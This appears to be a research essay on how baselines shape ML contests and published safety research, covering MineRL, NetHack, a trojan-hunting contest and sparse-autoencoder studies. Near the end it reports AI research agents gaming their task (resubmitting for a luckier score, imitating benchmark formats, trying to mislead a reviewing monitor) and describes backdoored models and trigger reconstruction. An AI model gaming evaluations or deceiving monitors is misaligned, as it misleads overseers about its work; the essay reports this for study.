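| 2020, demonstrations and practice | Four learned | Banned, with disguised actions | 39.55 |
| 2020, demonstrations only | The same four | Banned, with disguised actions | 13.29 |
| 2021, research | Five learned | Banned, with disguised actions | 76.97 |
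| 2021, introductory | Three using scripted actions | Allowed | 645.55 |

In 2019, many entrants told the organisers that the baselines had been crucial to their work, and 25 teams beat the baselines by a wide margin. But only two of the top nine entries were modified baselines, and they came eighth and ninth. The top four teams all split the task into stages, with a separate part of the agent choosing between stages. The ninth-placed team, karolisram, also won the runner-up research prize for learning without any human data, so a modified baseline can still interest the judges.

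The 2019 teams worked hard to shorten the list of possible actions by hand, which the organisers thought made their methods too specific to Minecraft. In 2020, the organisers therefore disguised each action as 64 numbers with no obvious meaning. They did the same to the agent's inventory, but not to the camera images. Entrants could no longer write a rule for making a pickaxe because they couldn't tell which numbers meant "make a pickaxe".

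This made the contest much harder. The average first-round score of the top nine teams fell from 31.77 to 8.13. *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best supplied method scored 2.94 and that 17 teams beat it. At least four of the top nine dealt with the disguise in the same way, using K-means clustering to sort the actions in human recordings into groups and having the agent choose a group.

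Guss and colleagues attribute the popularity of clustering to the disguised actions. But all four baselines used clustering, so entrants may have copied it. The team NoActionWasted found that training directly on the disguised actions didn't work, which suggests that some teams would have needed clustering anyway. A contest with the same disguised actions but no clustering in the baselines would have distinguished between these explanations.

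The organisers also suspected that shared techniques had made the scores more alike, because the standard deviation of the top nine fell from 10.22 in 2019 to 5.72 in 2020. This is weak evidence, since the average fell by a larger proportion, which left the scores more spread out relative to the average.

In 2021, the MineRL organisers added an introductory track where entrants could use scripts, unlimited training and the original actions. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani et al., 2022) reports that agents in this track obtained the contest's first diamonds. The track's two best teams also took the top two places in the research track, which had stricter rules. WinOrGoHome scored 645.55 in the introductory track and 22.97 in the research track, while X3 scored 442.38 and 76.97.

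The gap between the tracks can't come from differences in the teams' ability, but it doesn't show the effect of scripted baselines alone. X3 scripted everything except chopping trees, perhaps encouraged by the supplied examples. WinOrGoHome won the track that supplied scripted baselines, but it used reinforcement learning, with 20 actions and a reward system that it had designed by hand. Its agent trained on about 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times the limit in the research track. The extra training helped it win, as did knowledge of the game that the research track prohibited.

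None of the top four research entries in 2021 seems to have extended the organisers' code. WinOrGoHome instead built on NoActionWasted's method from the year before and raised the score from 12.79 to 22.97. This was possible because the 2020 rules required entrants to publish their source code.

### Scripts win without a baseline

NetHack is a text-based game in which players explore a dungeon of around 50 levels to retrieve an amulet. The dungeon is different every time, and a player who dies must start again. The organisers of the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021 wanted to compare learned agents with hand-written programs, so they offered a prize for the best of each kind and another for the best agent overall.

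The organizers of the 2021 NetHack Challenge supplied a neural network that learned by trial and error, along with two trained copies. During the contest, one of the teams published a better network that also took little compute to train. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that the vast majority of submissions were built on these two baselines. There was no baseline for hand-written programs, so entrants who chose that approach started from scratch and often wrote thousands of lines of code.

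Even so, hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry in the neural track. The supplied network averaged about 400 and the published one about 700. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) found in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* that hand-written agents scored more than four times as high as neural ones. The two ratios probably differ because RAPH relied heavily on hand-written rules.

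The baselines clearly didn't prevent strong entries of a completely different kind. Their influence on the other entrants is less clear, because Hambro and colleagues counted submissions, not teams, and a team can submit many versions of the same network. The separate prize also gave entrants a reason to work on neural networks even if they expected scripts to score higher.

The game itself favoured scripts over neural networks. A programmer who knows NetHack can tell an agent when to eat, pray or run away, whereas a network has to learn these strategies from rare rewards. Training a network also took a lot of computing power. Kakao Brain, the team whose method Hambro and colleagues chose to represent purely neural agents, trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps using 16 graphics cards. The contest lasted 144 days, which gave entrants who wrote scripts time to make up for having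 no starter code.

RAPH made more limited use of the supplied network, training a version of it to fight monsters and writing rules for exploring, eating and managing equipment. Like the routing finalists, it kept the supplied method for one part of the task and built the rest itself, although its baseline was much weaker than theirs.

Piterbarg and colleagues later modified AutoAscend's code to record which strategy it was following, generated a large set of demonstrations and trained neural networks on them. When trained only on recordings, their best network improved on earlier neural agents by 127%, but making networks larger wasn't enough on its own to match the best scripts.

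### A baseline held back for a month

The European Space Agency's Trojan Horse Hunt was the only one of the four contests to deal directly with AI security. It ran on Kaggle for three months in 2025 and attracted 217 teams. The organisers made 45 copies of a model that forecasts spacecraft data, retraining them so that all but one had its own trojan. When a trojaned copy's input contained its trigger, a short pattern in the data, the copy repeated the pattern in its forecast. Entrants had to reconstruct the triggers and could compare the copies with the original model.

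*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest whose baseline adapted Neural Cleanse, one of the baselines from the 2022 trojan contest. The adapted version searched for a pattern that changed the forecast a lot and also reappeared in it. The organisers say they withheld its code for the first month to avoid biasing early entries towards their approach. The organisers of the other three contests don't report doing this.

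The baseline was weak. It scored 0.150 on an error scale from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst possible), while a flat line for every trigger scored 0.173. The winner, AmbrosM, scored 0.044. Only about a third of the teams beat the baseline, and Kotowski and colleagues attribute their success largely to a notebook that another entrant had published. The notebook scored 0.098, and the teams ranked 15th to 30th copied it.

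Kotowski and colleagues describe the methods of seven of the top 14 teams, all of which searched for patterns with properties similar to those the baseline looked for. The organisers had expected more variety, such as methods that compared the weights of the clean and trojaned models. They don't know whether nobody tried this or it didn't work well enough to reach the top. Kotowski and colleagues also don't count how many teams extended the baseline.

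The similarity probably didn't come mainly from the baseline's code. Most of the improvement in the best score came during the first month, before the organisers released the code. Neural Cleanse was also already well known, and the organisers had told entrants that a trojaned model repeats its trigger, which gave them a reason to look for repeated patterns.

AmbrosM used the same fact in another way. If f is the model, X is ordinary data and δ is a guess at the trigger, the model's reaction to the guess is

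G(δ) = f(X + δ) − f(X)

The model's reaction to the true trigger is roughly the trigger itself, so AmbrosM could replace a good guess with the model's reaction to it and repeat this to get closer to the answer. This worked very well for some triggers, but it would fail on a trojan that responded with anything other than a copy of its trigger.

There is better evidence that an example in the contest documentation influenced the winner. AmbrosM started from 35 simple shapes and took their size from this example, which showed a sine wave as a trigger. One of the hidden triggers was the same kind of wave upside down, and it was one of the easiest to reconstruct. Withholding the baseline's code couldn't prevent this kind of influence.

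Entrants had no limit on computing time either, which made exhaustive searches practical. AmbrosM's method took more than 13 hours to run, compared with 42 minutes for the baseline. Kotowski and colleagues warn that exhaustive searches wouldn't scale to triggers of unknown length or models with more complicated reactions.

### Strength, variety and openness

A strong method seems to widen the range of approaches entrants try when it solves a separable part of the task. The routing solver had this effect in the dynamic problem. So did VPT when it replaced the weaker BASALT baseline in 2022, since the top three teams all used it but for different purposes. When a strong method solves nearly the whole task, as in the static routing problem, entrants can do little except tune it.

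Entrants may be locked in to the baseline more often than these records suggest. Retrospective papers usually omit entrants who try a new idea, score below the baseline and give up. Finalists are also the entrants most able to replace a supplied method, so counts based on them probably understate how many others stayed close to it.

Supplying several methods doesn't guarantee variety. The four baselines in the 2020 diamond contest used different learning algorithms but handled the disguised actions in the same way, and many of the entries handled them that way too. The NetHack baselines were both neural networks, yet the best entries were scripts. We can't tell from either contest what would have happened if the organisers had supplied both a good script and a good learned agent for the same prize.

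Entrants also copied from each other. At least 16 teams in the Space Agency's contest used another entrant's notebook, and a team's published network became one of the two main starting points in the NetHack Challenge. The open group in the TopCoder experiment clustered similarly. Withholding the organisers' code may therefore do little to keep entries varied if entrants can publish their own code at any time.

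## Do weak comparisons also steer published safety research?

Weak comparisons are common in published machine learning, and at least one major line of safety research lost support after researchers tested it against simple methods. Researchers have more control over comparisons in their own papers than in contests, where the organisers choose the baseline. In a paper, they choose which methods they have to beat and can change that choice after seeing the results.

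The largest surveys of weak baselines cover fields outside AI safety, so they show how easily weak comparisons get published but don't measure how often safety researchers make them.

### How common weak comparisons are

Engineers simulate air, water and plasma by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change over space and time. Many researchers have trained neural networks to do this faster than standard numerical methods. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every paper that compared the two for fluids and found 82, of which 76 claimed to beat a standard method.

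McGreivy and Hakim checked the 76 claims against two rules. The methods should be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the numerical method should be efficient for the equation being solved. The first rule matters because a standard solver runs faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. In an invented example, a solver takes 100 seconds to get within 0.1% of the truth, while a neural network takes one second to get within 3%. The network looks 100 times faster, but the same solver might get within 3% in half a second on a coarser grid.

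Of the 76 papers, 60 (79%) broke at least one rule. Of those 60, 25 compared against an inefficient numerical method, and the other 35 broke only the rule about equal accuracy or time. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the baseline beat the neural network in seven. The most cited paper had reported a speed-up of up to 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times against the stronger baseline. The second most cited had reported a network 24 times faster than its baseline, but the network was 10 times slower than the stronger one.

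Papers that made fair comparisons tended to report smaller improvements, so a researcher who builds on the most impressive result in this field is more likely to build on one with a weak baseline. The two most cited papers became influential despite their weak baselines, each with more than 900 citations by July 2023. Other researchers may have cited them for their methods and not their speed. McGreivy and Hakim judged every paper themselves, though when they were unsure about a paper, they counted its comparison as fair.

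Weak comparisons are also common in graph learning, where networks learn from data about connections, such as which papers cite each other. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* reports that 67.1% of 885 peer-reviewed papers had at least one result significantly below a value already on record.

A paper counts if even one of its results is too low. If 10% of reported values were too low and a typical paper contained ten values, about 65% of papers would have at least one low value by chance. On the worst dataset, 29.6% of individual results were too low. Any difference between two results also counts as significant if neither has an error estimate.

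Some of the gaps were large, however. In 38.5% of cases, the better value would have closed at least half the distance between the reported result and the best result on record. For example, a paper might report 70% for a method that had already reached 75% elsewhere, when the record was 80%. The problem was less common on a group of datasets with a maintained public leaderboard, where authors can easily look up earlier results.

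The leaderboard also shows that on a dataset called Cornell, 57.3% of papers reported no method that beat the best known result for a plain neural network that ignores the connections. Some of those plain-network results may have come out after the papers, so the authors couldn't always have known about them.

### Building the missing baseline automatically

A missing baseline is now cheap to build. The 36 studies for which Ellington had a language model build baselines came from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The model, Claude Opus 5, received the data for each prediction task, and Ellington scored its baselines with the formula

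strength = (automatic baseline − trivial predictor) / (published model − trivial predictor)

A strength of 0% means the automatic baseline is no better than a trivial predictor, such as one that always gives the most common answer, and 100% means it matches the published model. The median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. If the trivial predictor were right 50% of the time and the published model 90%, a baseline with the median strength would be right about 88% of the time.

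These baselines weren't always simple. The prompt asked for a reasonable baseline, and 47 of the 157 programs that produced a score used PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. The main limits on each program were 30 minutes of running time on ordinary processors and a ban on pretrained models. The agent could also often read the published score it had to match, though not the test answers. Another 23 attempts produced no score. Counting these as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but doesn't change the median.

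Deep learning was clearly better on some tasks. In six of the 36, the automatic baseline recovered less than half of the gap, and all six used raw data such as genetic sequences or the positions of atoms. A simple baseline therefore doesn't always come close to the published model's performance, and reviewers can't know whether it will until somebody builds one.

### Why weak comparisons survive review

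A reviewer can easily notice that a baseline is missing, but usually has to run the code to find out that one is badly tuned. Reviewers also have less time for each paper. Ellington reports that submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026.

Choosing a strong baseline also takes expertise. McGreivy and Hakim point out that even specialists find it hard to predict which numerical method will be fastest on a given equation, and many machine-learning researchers aren't specialists in numerical methods. They also blame incentives, because journals and conferences prefer new ideas with positive results. Researchers make many small choices about what to test and report, and if each one slightly favours the new method, the final comparison can be very misleading even if nobody meant to deceive. Three papers in their review reported a stronger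 baseline in the main text or appendix but used a weaker one in the abstract.

McGreivy and Hakim tested for selective reporting by examining papers that use a kind of neural network researchers already know is slower than standard methods. In a random sample of 60 such papers, only seven mentioned its speed relative to standard methods, five of them in the abstract. By contrast, 61 of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard method said so in the abstract. Authors are apparently less likely to mention speed when their method is slower.

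Most of these pressures exist in safety research too. Members of Confirm Labs, for instance, complained that papers on attacking language models often compared their methods with badly tuned rivals. But none of these studies includes a count of weak baselines across safety papers, so the best evidence comes from following one method closely.

### Sparse autoencoders and their simple rivals

Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment in a text as a list of numbers, called activations. A single position in this list, or neuron, usually responds to several unrelated things, which makes the activations hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder converts them into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so that they can see what a model is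 processing and adjust it.

The autoencoder has two steps:

z = σ(xW₁ + b₁)

x̂ = zW₂ + b₂

Here x is the list of activations, z is the list of features, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to reconstruct x from z. The function σ sets weak features to zero. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are numbers that training adjusts to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts the active features, and λ controls the balance between them. Training needs no labels. Afterwards, another language model typically looks at the texts that activate each feature and writes a short description of that feature.

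The simpler methods start from a concept that somebody has already chosen. A linear probe learns a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high when the concept is present. Difference-in-means requires even less work. It takes the average activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

To detect the concept in a new text, a researcher multiplies the model's activations on that text by w and adds up the results. To steer the model towards the concept, they add a multiple of w to the activations while the model writes. Prompting is simpler. The researcher asks a language model whether a text contains the concept, or asks the model to include the concept in what it writes.

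*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared all of these on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. It used ready-made autoencoders and took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the autoencoders' feature descriptions. Methods that needed labelled data got 144 generated texts per concept. In the steering test, a language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was their harmonic mean, so a fluent reply that followed the instruction but left out the concept got 0.

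| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 92.9% | 0.89 |
| LoRA | Not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 93.8% | 0.54 |
| Difference-in-means | 94.2% | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 69.5% | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labels | 91.7% | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 94.0% | 0.10 |
| Word counts | 91.4% | Not tested |

LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by training only a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own new method, which learns to detect and steer at the same time.

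The autoencoders did much worse than the simple methods at detection. But when Wu and colleagues used the labelled texts to pick the best feature for each concept, the autoencoders' AUROC rose from 69.5% to 91.7%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from choosing features by their original descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions often concern individual words and miss broader ideas.

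A classifier that only counted words, without looking inside the model, did almost as well as the best autoencoder features. Wu and colleagues explain that it exploits statistical quirks of machine-written text. Because word counts nearly solve the test, it can't show much about which method is best for understanding a model.

The steering results are less clear than the paper's subtitle suggests ("Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders"). Prompting and fine-tuning easily beat the autoencoders. Difference-in-means beat them by only 0.07 on a two-point scale, and won about 59% of the comparisons on individual concepts. The linear probe, one of the best methods for detecting concepts, steered worse than the autoencoders.

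### When promising results disappeared

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders improve detection for a researcher who already has the standard methods. They ran the tests under conditions that they thought should favour autoencoders. They found that autoencoders sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of standard methods didn't consistently improve its results. Testing the combination is fairer than counting wins, since any method will win on a few datasets by luck if there are enough of them.

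Autoencoders also looked promising for finding misleading patterns in data, spotting poor-quality datasets and classifying longer texts. Each time, the researchers then found a simple method without autoencoders that did about as well.

In the blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers admit that they were "initially tricked by promising results" and that the improvements vanished when they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They add that they had wanted autoencoders to win. They describe the new results as "substantially more negative" than those they had published a few months earlier. If they had stopped at the first comparison, they would have published several apparent successes. Their account is rare first-hand evidence of how a weak baseline could have kept researchers working on a method.

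### Google DeepMind changes its priorities

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the same team reported testing autoencoders on a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Linear probes did better and took little compute to run. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave lower priority to fundamental research on autoencoders for the time being.

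*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a broader change that followed, in which the team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. It now prefers methods that researchers can test on current models, using tasks connected to a concrete safety goal. Nanda cites Anthropic research on whether a Claude model detects that it is being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

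This is the clearest case in safety research of a strong, simple baseline changing what people work on. The researchers name the comparison as a reason for the change, which is better evidence than the timing alone. But it wasn't their only reason, and the studies aren't independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda helped write both the Google DeepMind post and the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues.

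The case also shows that a method can improve steadily on its own score without becoming more useful. Newer autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately for a given number of active features, but Kantamneni and colleagues warn in their blog post that reconstruction may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

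### The case for keeping autoencoders

The best argument for autoencoders is that they might find things nobody thought to look for. A researcher can't train a probe for an unknown danger, but an autoencoder might still produce a feature for it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the supervised methods in their benchmark require a concept chosen in advance. Their comparison doesn't test discovery, and neither does Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts.

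It is uncertain whether autoencoders are good at discovery. The features they missed in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data are evidence against it. So are the results of *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether features match the steps in a model's reasoning. The researchers replace one feature's value with its value from a different input, then check whether the model's answer changes as it should. A supervised method did best. The autoencoders' features did no better than individual neurons, so rewriting the activations as autoencoder features brought no benefit on this test.

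Another reply is that critics chose the wrong features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag each post with its topics. For each forum, they kept up to 50 features that best matched a particular tag, such as "baseball", meaning they were active mainly on posts with that tag. For several forums, autoencoders using these features steered a Gemma model about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. The autoencoders still did worse than prompting.

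This is a real improvement, but the comparison with LoRA favours the autoencoders. The LoRA score came from *AxBench*'s original concepts, not the new ones. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that the autoencoders nearly caught up with prompting at including the right concept, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain. However, their method relies on labelled posts, so it gives up the advantage of not needing to know the concepts beforehand.

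Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that prompting can be an unfair baseline, because developers train models to follow prompts. The objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn how a model works, but someone who only wants to change what it writes has no reason to ignore the easiest method. Even they describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, and they see more use for it in research than in products.

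Autoencoders still get attention from researchers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, devotes a large part of a chapter to them and their newer variants. It also covers their faults, such as features that never activate and features that change when researchers repeat the training. The survey treats the pragmatic approach that Google DeepMind adopted as one of six directions for the field, alongside the older ambition of understanding models completely.

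### Scale as a missing baseline

Some safety research lacks a comparison with a larger model. If larger models do better on a safety benchmark without any added safety work, a developer can raise its score just by spending more on training. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this might happen. The group included Mazeika and Hendrycks, who had organised the trojan detection contests.

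They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. From these, they calculated a single capability score for each model, using a weighted sum chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. It captured 70.8%. They then correlated the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

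| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Accurate answers about long texts, used in research on human oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
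| GCG attacks | Resisting text designed to cause harmful output | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The top four benchmarks in the table therefore follow general ability at least as closely as a typical ability test does. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied measure something closely tied to capability. Correlations with training compute are similar, at 83.1% for TruthfulQA and 91.6% for QuALITY.

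The missing baseline in these cases is the score that an equally capable model would get without the new safety method. Suppose a developer releases a more capable model with a new honesty technique, and it scores 60 on a truthfulness test where its predecessor scored 50. If other models of that ability typically score 58, only 2 of the 10 points could reflect the technique. This calculation needs only the published scores of other models.

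Whether larger models score better can depend on the metric. Ren and colleagues studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while a measure based only on the gap between confidence and accuracy had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so researchers who use it to compare models may mistake a more accurate model for a better calibrated one.

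Benchmarks that correlate highly with capability can reasonably be defended, because a researcher can apply a safety method to one model and compare its scores before and after, which rules out a larger model as the explanation. Ren and colleagues reply that norms requiring this kind of control have historically been weak, and that a popular benchmark creates strong pressure to break them. In early research on how well models cope with corrupted inputs, for example, some metrics controlled for general ability, but later work drifted towards tests that correlate more closely with it. Developers can also ignore a benchmark's intended use. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a set of unambiguous questions only as a check on the ambiguous ones. The unambiguous questions have a correlation of 76.8% with capability, but Google DeepMind has used them as a safety measure.

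The negative correlations create the opposite problem, which is that a small, weak model will tend to get a good safety score on WMDP because it answers questions on biology, and most other subjects, poorly. A method that removes dangerous knowledge from a model should therefore have to beat a less capable model that never learned it, while leaving the original model as useful as before.

These correlations come from models available by 2024 and may not hold for current ones. They also cover chat models answering questions, whereas many newer benchmarks test agents that use software tools. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on four of these newer benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.10, below the 0.25 that four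 random rankings would average.

If general ability raised all four scores, the rankings should have agreed much more than they did. General ability could still raise some scores and lower others, as in Ren and colleagues' results, or the benchmarks could measure different things. Four benchmarks are too few to tell which explanation is right. But a developer could look safe or unsafe depending on which benchmark it chose to report, just as an author can choose a weak baseline.

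### What safety benchmarks offer for comparison

Reviewers of safety benchmarks have recently paid more attention to another kind of reference point. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that only 38% explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. They compare measuring safety with measuring temperature, where fixed points such as the freezing point of water give the numbers meaning. A toxicity score has no such fixed point, so halving it doesn't necessarily halve the harm.

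One of their suggestions is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model accepts by how often people make such requests. In their example benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. These scores look similar, but after the adjustment, the model would accept a self-harm request about once in every 90,000 queries and a hateful or toxic one about once in every 15,000.

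A developer can use this to judge how much a failure rate might matter in practice, but not whether a simpler safeguard would have done as well. Judging that also requires reference methods, including very simple ones. Li and colleagues found that benchmarks for agents often score only safety, without checking whether the agent completed its task. On a benchmark that counts only harmful actions, an agent that did nothing would get a perfect score. No safeguard could beat it, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent is careful or useless.

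## What can organisers do to make baselines serve the research goal?

Organisers choose the baselines, the scoring rule and the prizes, so they could prevent many of the failures in earlier contests. But some proposed remedies have not been tested. In the table, "tested" means somebody compared results with and without the remedy, and "used" means organisers adopted it without such a comparison.

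| Remedy | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several different baselines | Tested on AI agents with no benefit, only advice for people | Building and tuning each one |
| Random, human and best-possible scores | Used | Almost nothing for random scores, much more for human ones |
| A starter kit without baseline code | Used | Newcomers struggle |
| Prizes for the method | Used, and a related rule tested on AI agents with mixed results | Expert judges' time |
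| Rules against hand-coding | Used | A harder contest, and enforcement |
| Held-out tasks of a different kind | Partly tested on AI agents, with good results | New test material |
| A reported tuning budget | Only advice | Almost nothing |

### Several baselines instead of one

The BASALT organisers recommended a varied set of baselines, so that entrants who copied one would not all copy the same thing. The closest experiment to a test of this advice used AI agents instead of people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five agents look for ways to train a small language model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some teams started with no human idea, some with one human idea shared by all five agents, and some with a different human idea for each agent. They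 ran each arrangement seven times.

Chen and colleagues sorted the agents' methods into eight families and measured their variety as

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of recent methods in each family. H is 0 if every method belongs to one family and 3 if all eight families are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4. The teams with five ideas didn't get better scores either.

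People might hold on to their own ideas longer than the agents did. The agents could also read each other's results and code, which probably helped them converge, as it seems to have done in the TopCoder experiment. Offering several baselines may therefore work better when entrants can't see each other's code. The baselines also need to differ in the assumption that matters most, and the four in the 2020 diamond contest didn't.

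### A floor and a ceiling

A random or do-nothing score takes almost no effort to produce, and the 2023 trojan contest shows how misleading a leaderboard can be without one. If the organisers built the system that entrants work on, they can often calculate a near-perfect score as well.

The organisers of Learning By Doing, a NeurIPS 2021 contest, did both. They wanted to bring together researchers from causality, control theory and reinforcement learning, three fields that study how to act on a system. In the chemistry track, entrants set eight inputs at the start of a simulated reaction to bring one substance to a target concentration. They had recordings of 20 earlier runs for each of 12 reactions but couldn't experiment. In the robot track, entrants wrote programs to steer the tips of 24 simulated arms along a path, without knowing how their commands affected the motors.

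The results come from *Learning by Doing* (Weichwald, Mogensen and colleagues, 2022). Lower scores are better, and the "oracle" is a solution that uses the system's true equations.

| | Chemistry | Robot arms |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.9686 | 100 |
| Third place | 0.3386 | 29.5 |
| Second place | 0.3385 | 16.1 |
| First place | 0.0890 | 0.918 |
| Oracle | 0.0872 | 1 |

An oracle is a very good reference for judging scores, but it is not always a true limit. In the chemistry track, the winner closed 99.8% of the gap between doing nothing and the oracle, and the runner-up closed 71%. Without the oracle, a score of 0.0890 would not have shown that the task was almost solved. The winner of the robot track beat the oracle, which was possible because the oracle only tried to follow the path, while the score also penalised large commands.

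Organisers can't calculate an oracle score if they don't know the right answer. They can use human scores instead, as in BASALT, but these cost more. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour for up to eight hours per idea, so their 30 human ideas could have cost $36,000. These reference scores help readers judge the results, but nobody has tested whether they change what entrants work on.

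### Withholding the baseline's code

Learning By Doing's starter kit also lacked baseline code. According to the *Tutorial*, the kit included an example notebook that showed how to read the submission template and generate an entry. When Ag2S asked for the baseline code, an organiser replied that it wouldn't add much to the kit. The European Space Agency's organisers withheld their code to avoid biasing entrants, but nothing in this reply suggests a similar motive.

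Ag2S was worried about a loss of 60 in the robot track. If the trial phase used the same scale as the final, that loss was already 40% of the way from doing nothing to the oracle. A beginner who knew the losses for doing nothing and for the oracle might have been less discouraged, even without the code.

The top three entries in the robot track used different approaches. The winner estimated the arms' equations of motion, the runner-up trained a neural network to make predictions, and the third-placed entrant used a simplified model of the arms. In the chemistry track, the second- and third-placed entries both used neural networks and had almost identical scores. Withholding the code evidently left room for variety, but there was no edition with the code for comparison.

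The contest did give the organisers an answer to one of their main research questions, which was whether it is better to model a system before deciding how to control it or to learn the effects of the controls directly. Modelling first won both tracks by a wide margin, but the same entrant, Ajoo, won both, so the entrant's skill may explain the result as well as the method does. The organisers had also told chemistry entrants the general form of the equations, which made modelling easier. A contest's documentation can contain hints like this even when the organisers withhold code.

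### Prizes for the method

Organisers can award prizes for research as well as for rank. Learning By Doing awarded $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 in each track by rank alone. BASALT gave research prizes to two teams that had worked on human preferences, though both scored below the baseline. Organisers can also pay more for a track with stricter rules. AIcrowd's *neurips 2021 minerl competition* (2021) promised bigger prizes for the diamond contest's research track than for its introductory track, which allowed scripts. None of these contests shows what entrants would have done under a different prize split.

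Chen and colleagues tested something similar on agents. In two runs, a team of agents could train a method only if a separate AI judge found it surprising enough given the existing literature. One run aimed to reduce sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's opinion, and the other aimed to reduce power seeking. The winning method's novelty score, on a scale of 1 to 100, rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking.

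The methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from runs without the judge. In a separate audit, where another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Two runs are too few to be sure, but they suggest that a prize for originality can produce original methods that don't serve the goal any better. Judges should therefore ask how a method would help with the stated goal, as well as whether it is new.

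### Rules against hand-coding

Disguising the actions in the diamond contests stopped entrants from writing scripts but also made the task much harder. A less drastic option is to allow any action and inspect the code. Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor read each method before training and reject any that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

A later check confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer; some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor seems to have worked fairly well, although it used the same model as the agents. The count also excludes any cheating that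 the check missed.

Organisers can enforce a rule against hand-coding by inspecting submissions, but they still have to decide what counts as hand-coding. They can avoid that decision if the final test includes tasks on which a solution hand-coded for the public tasks would fail.

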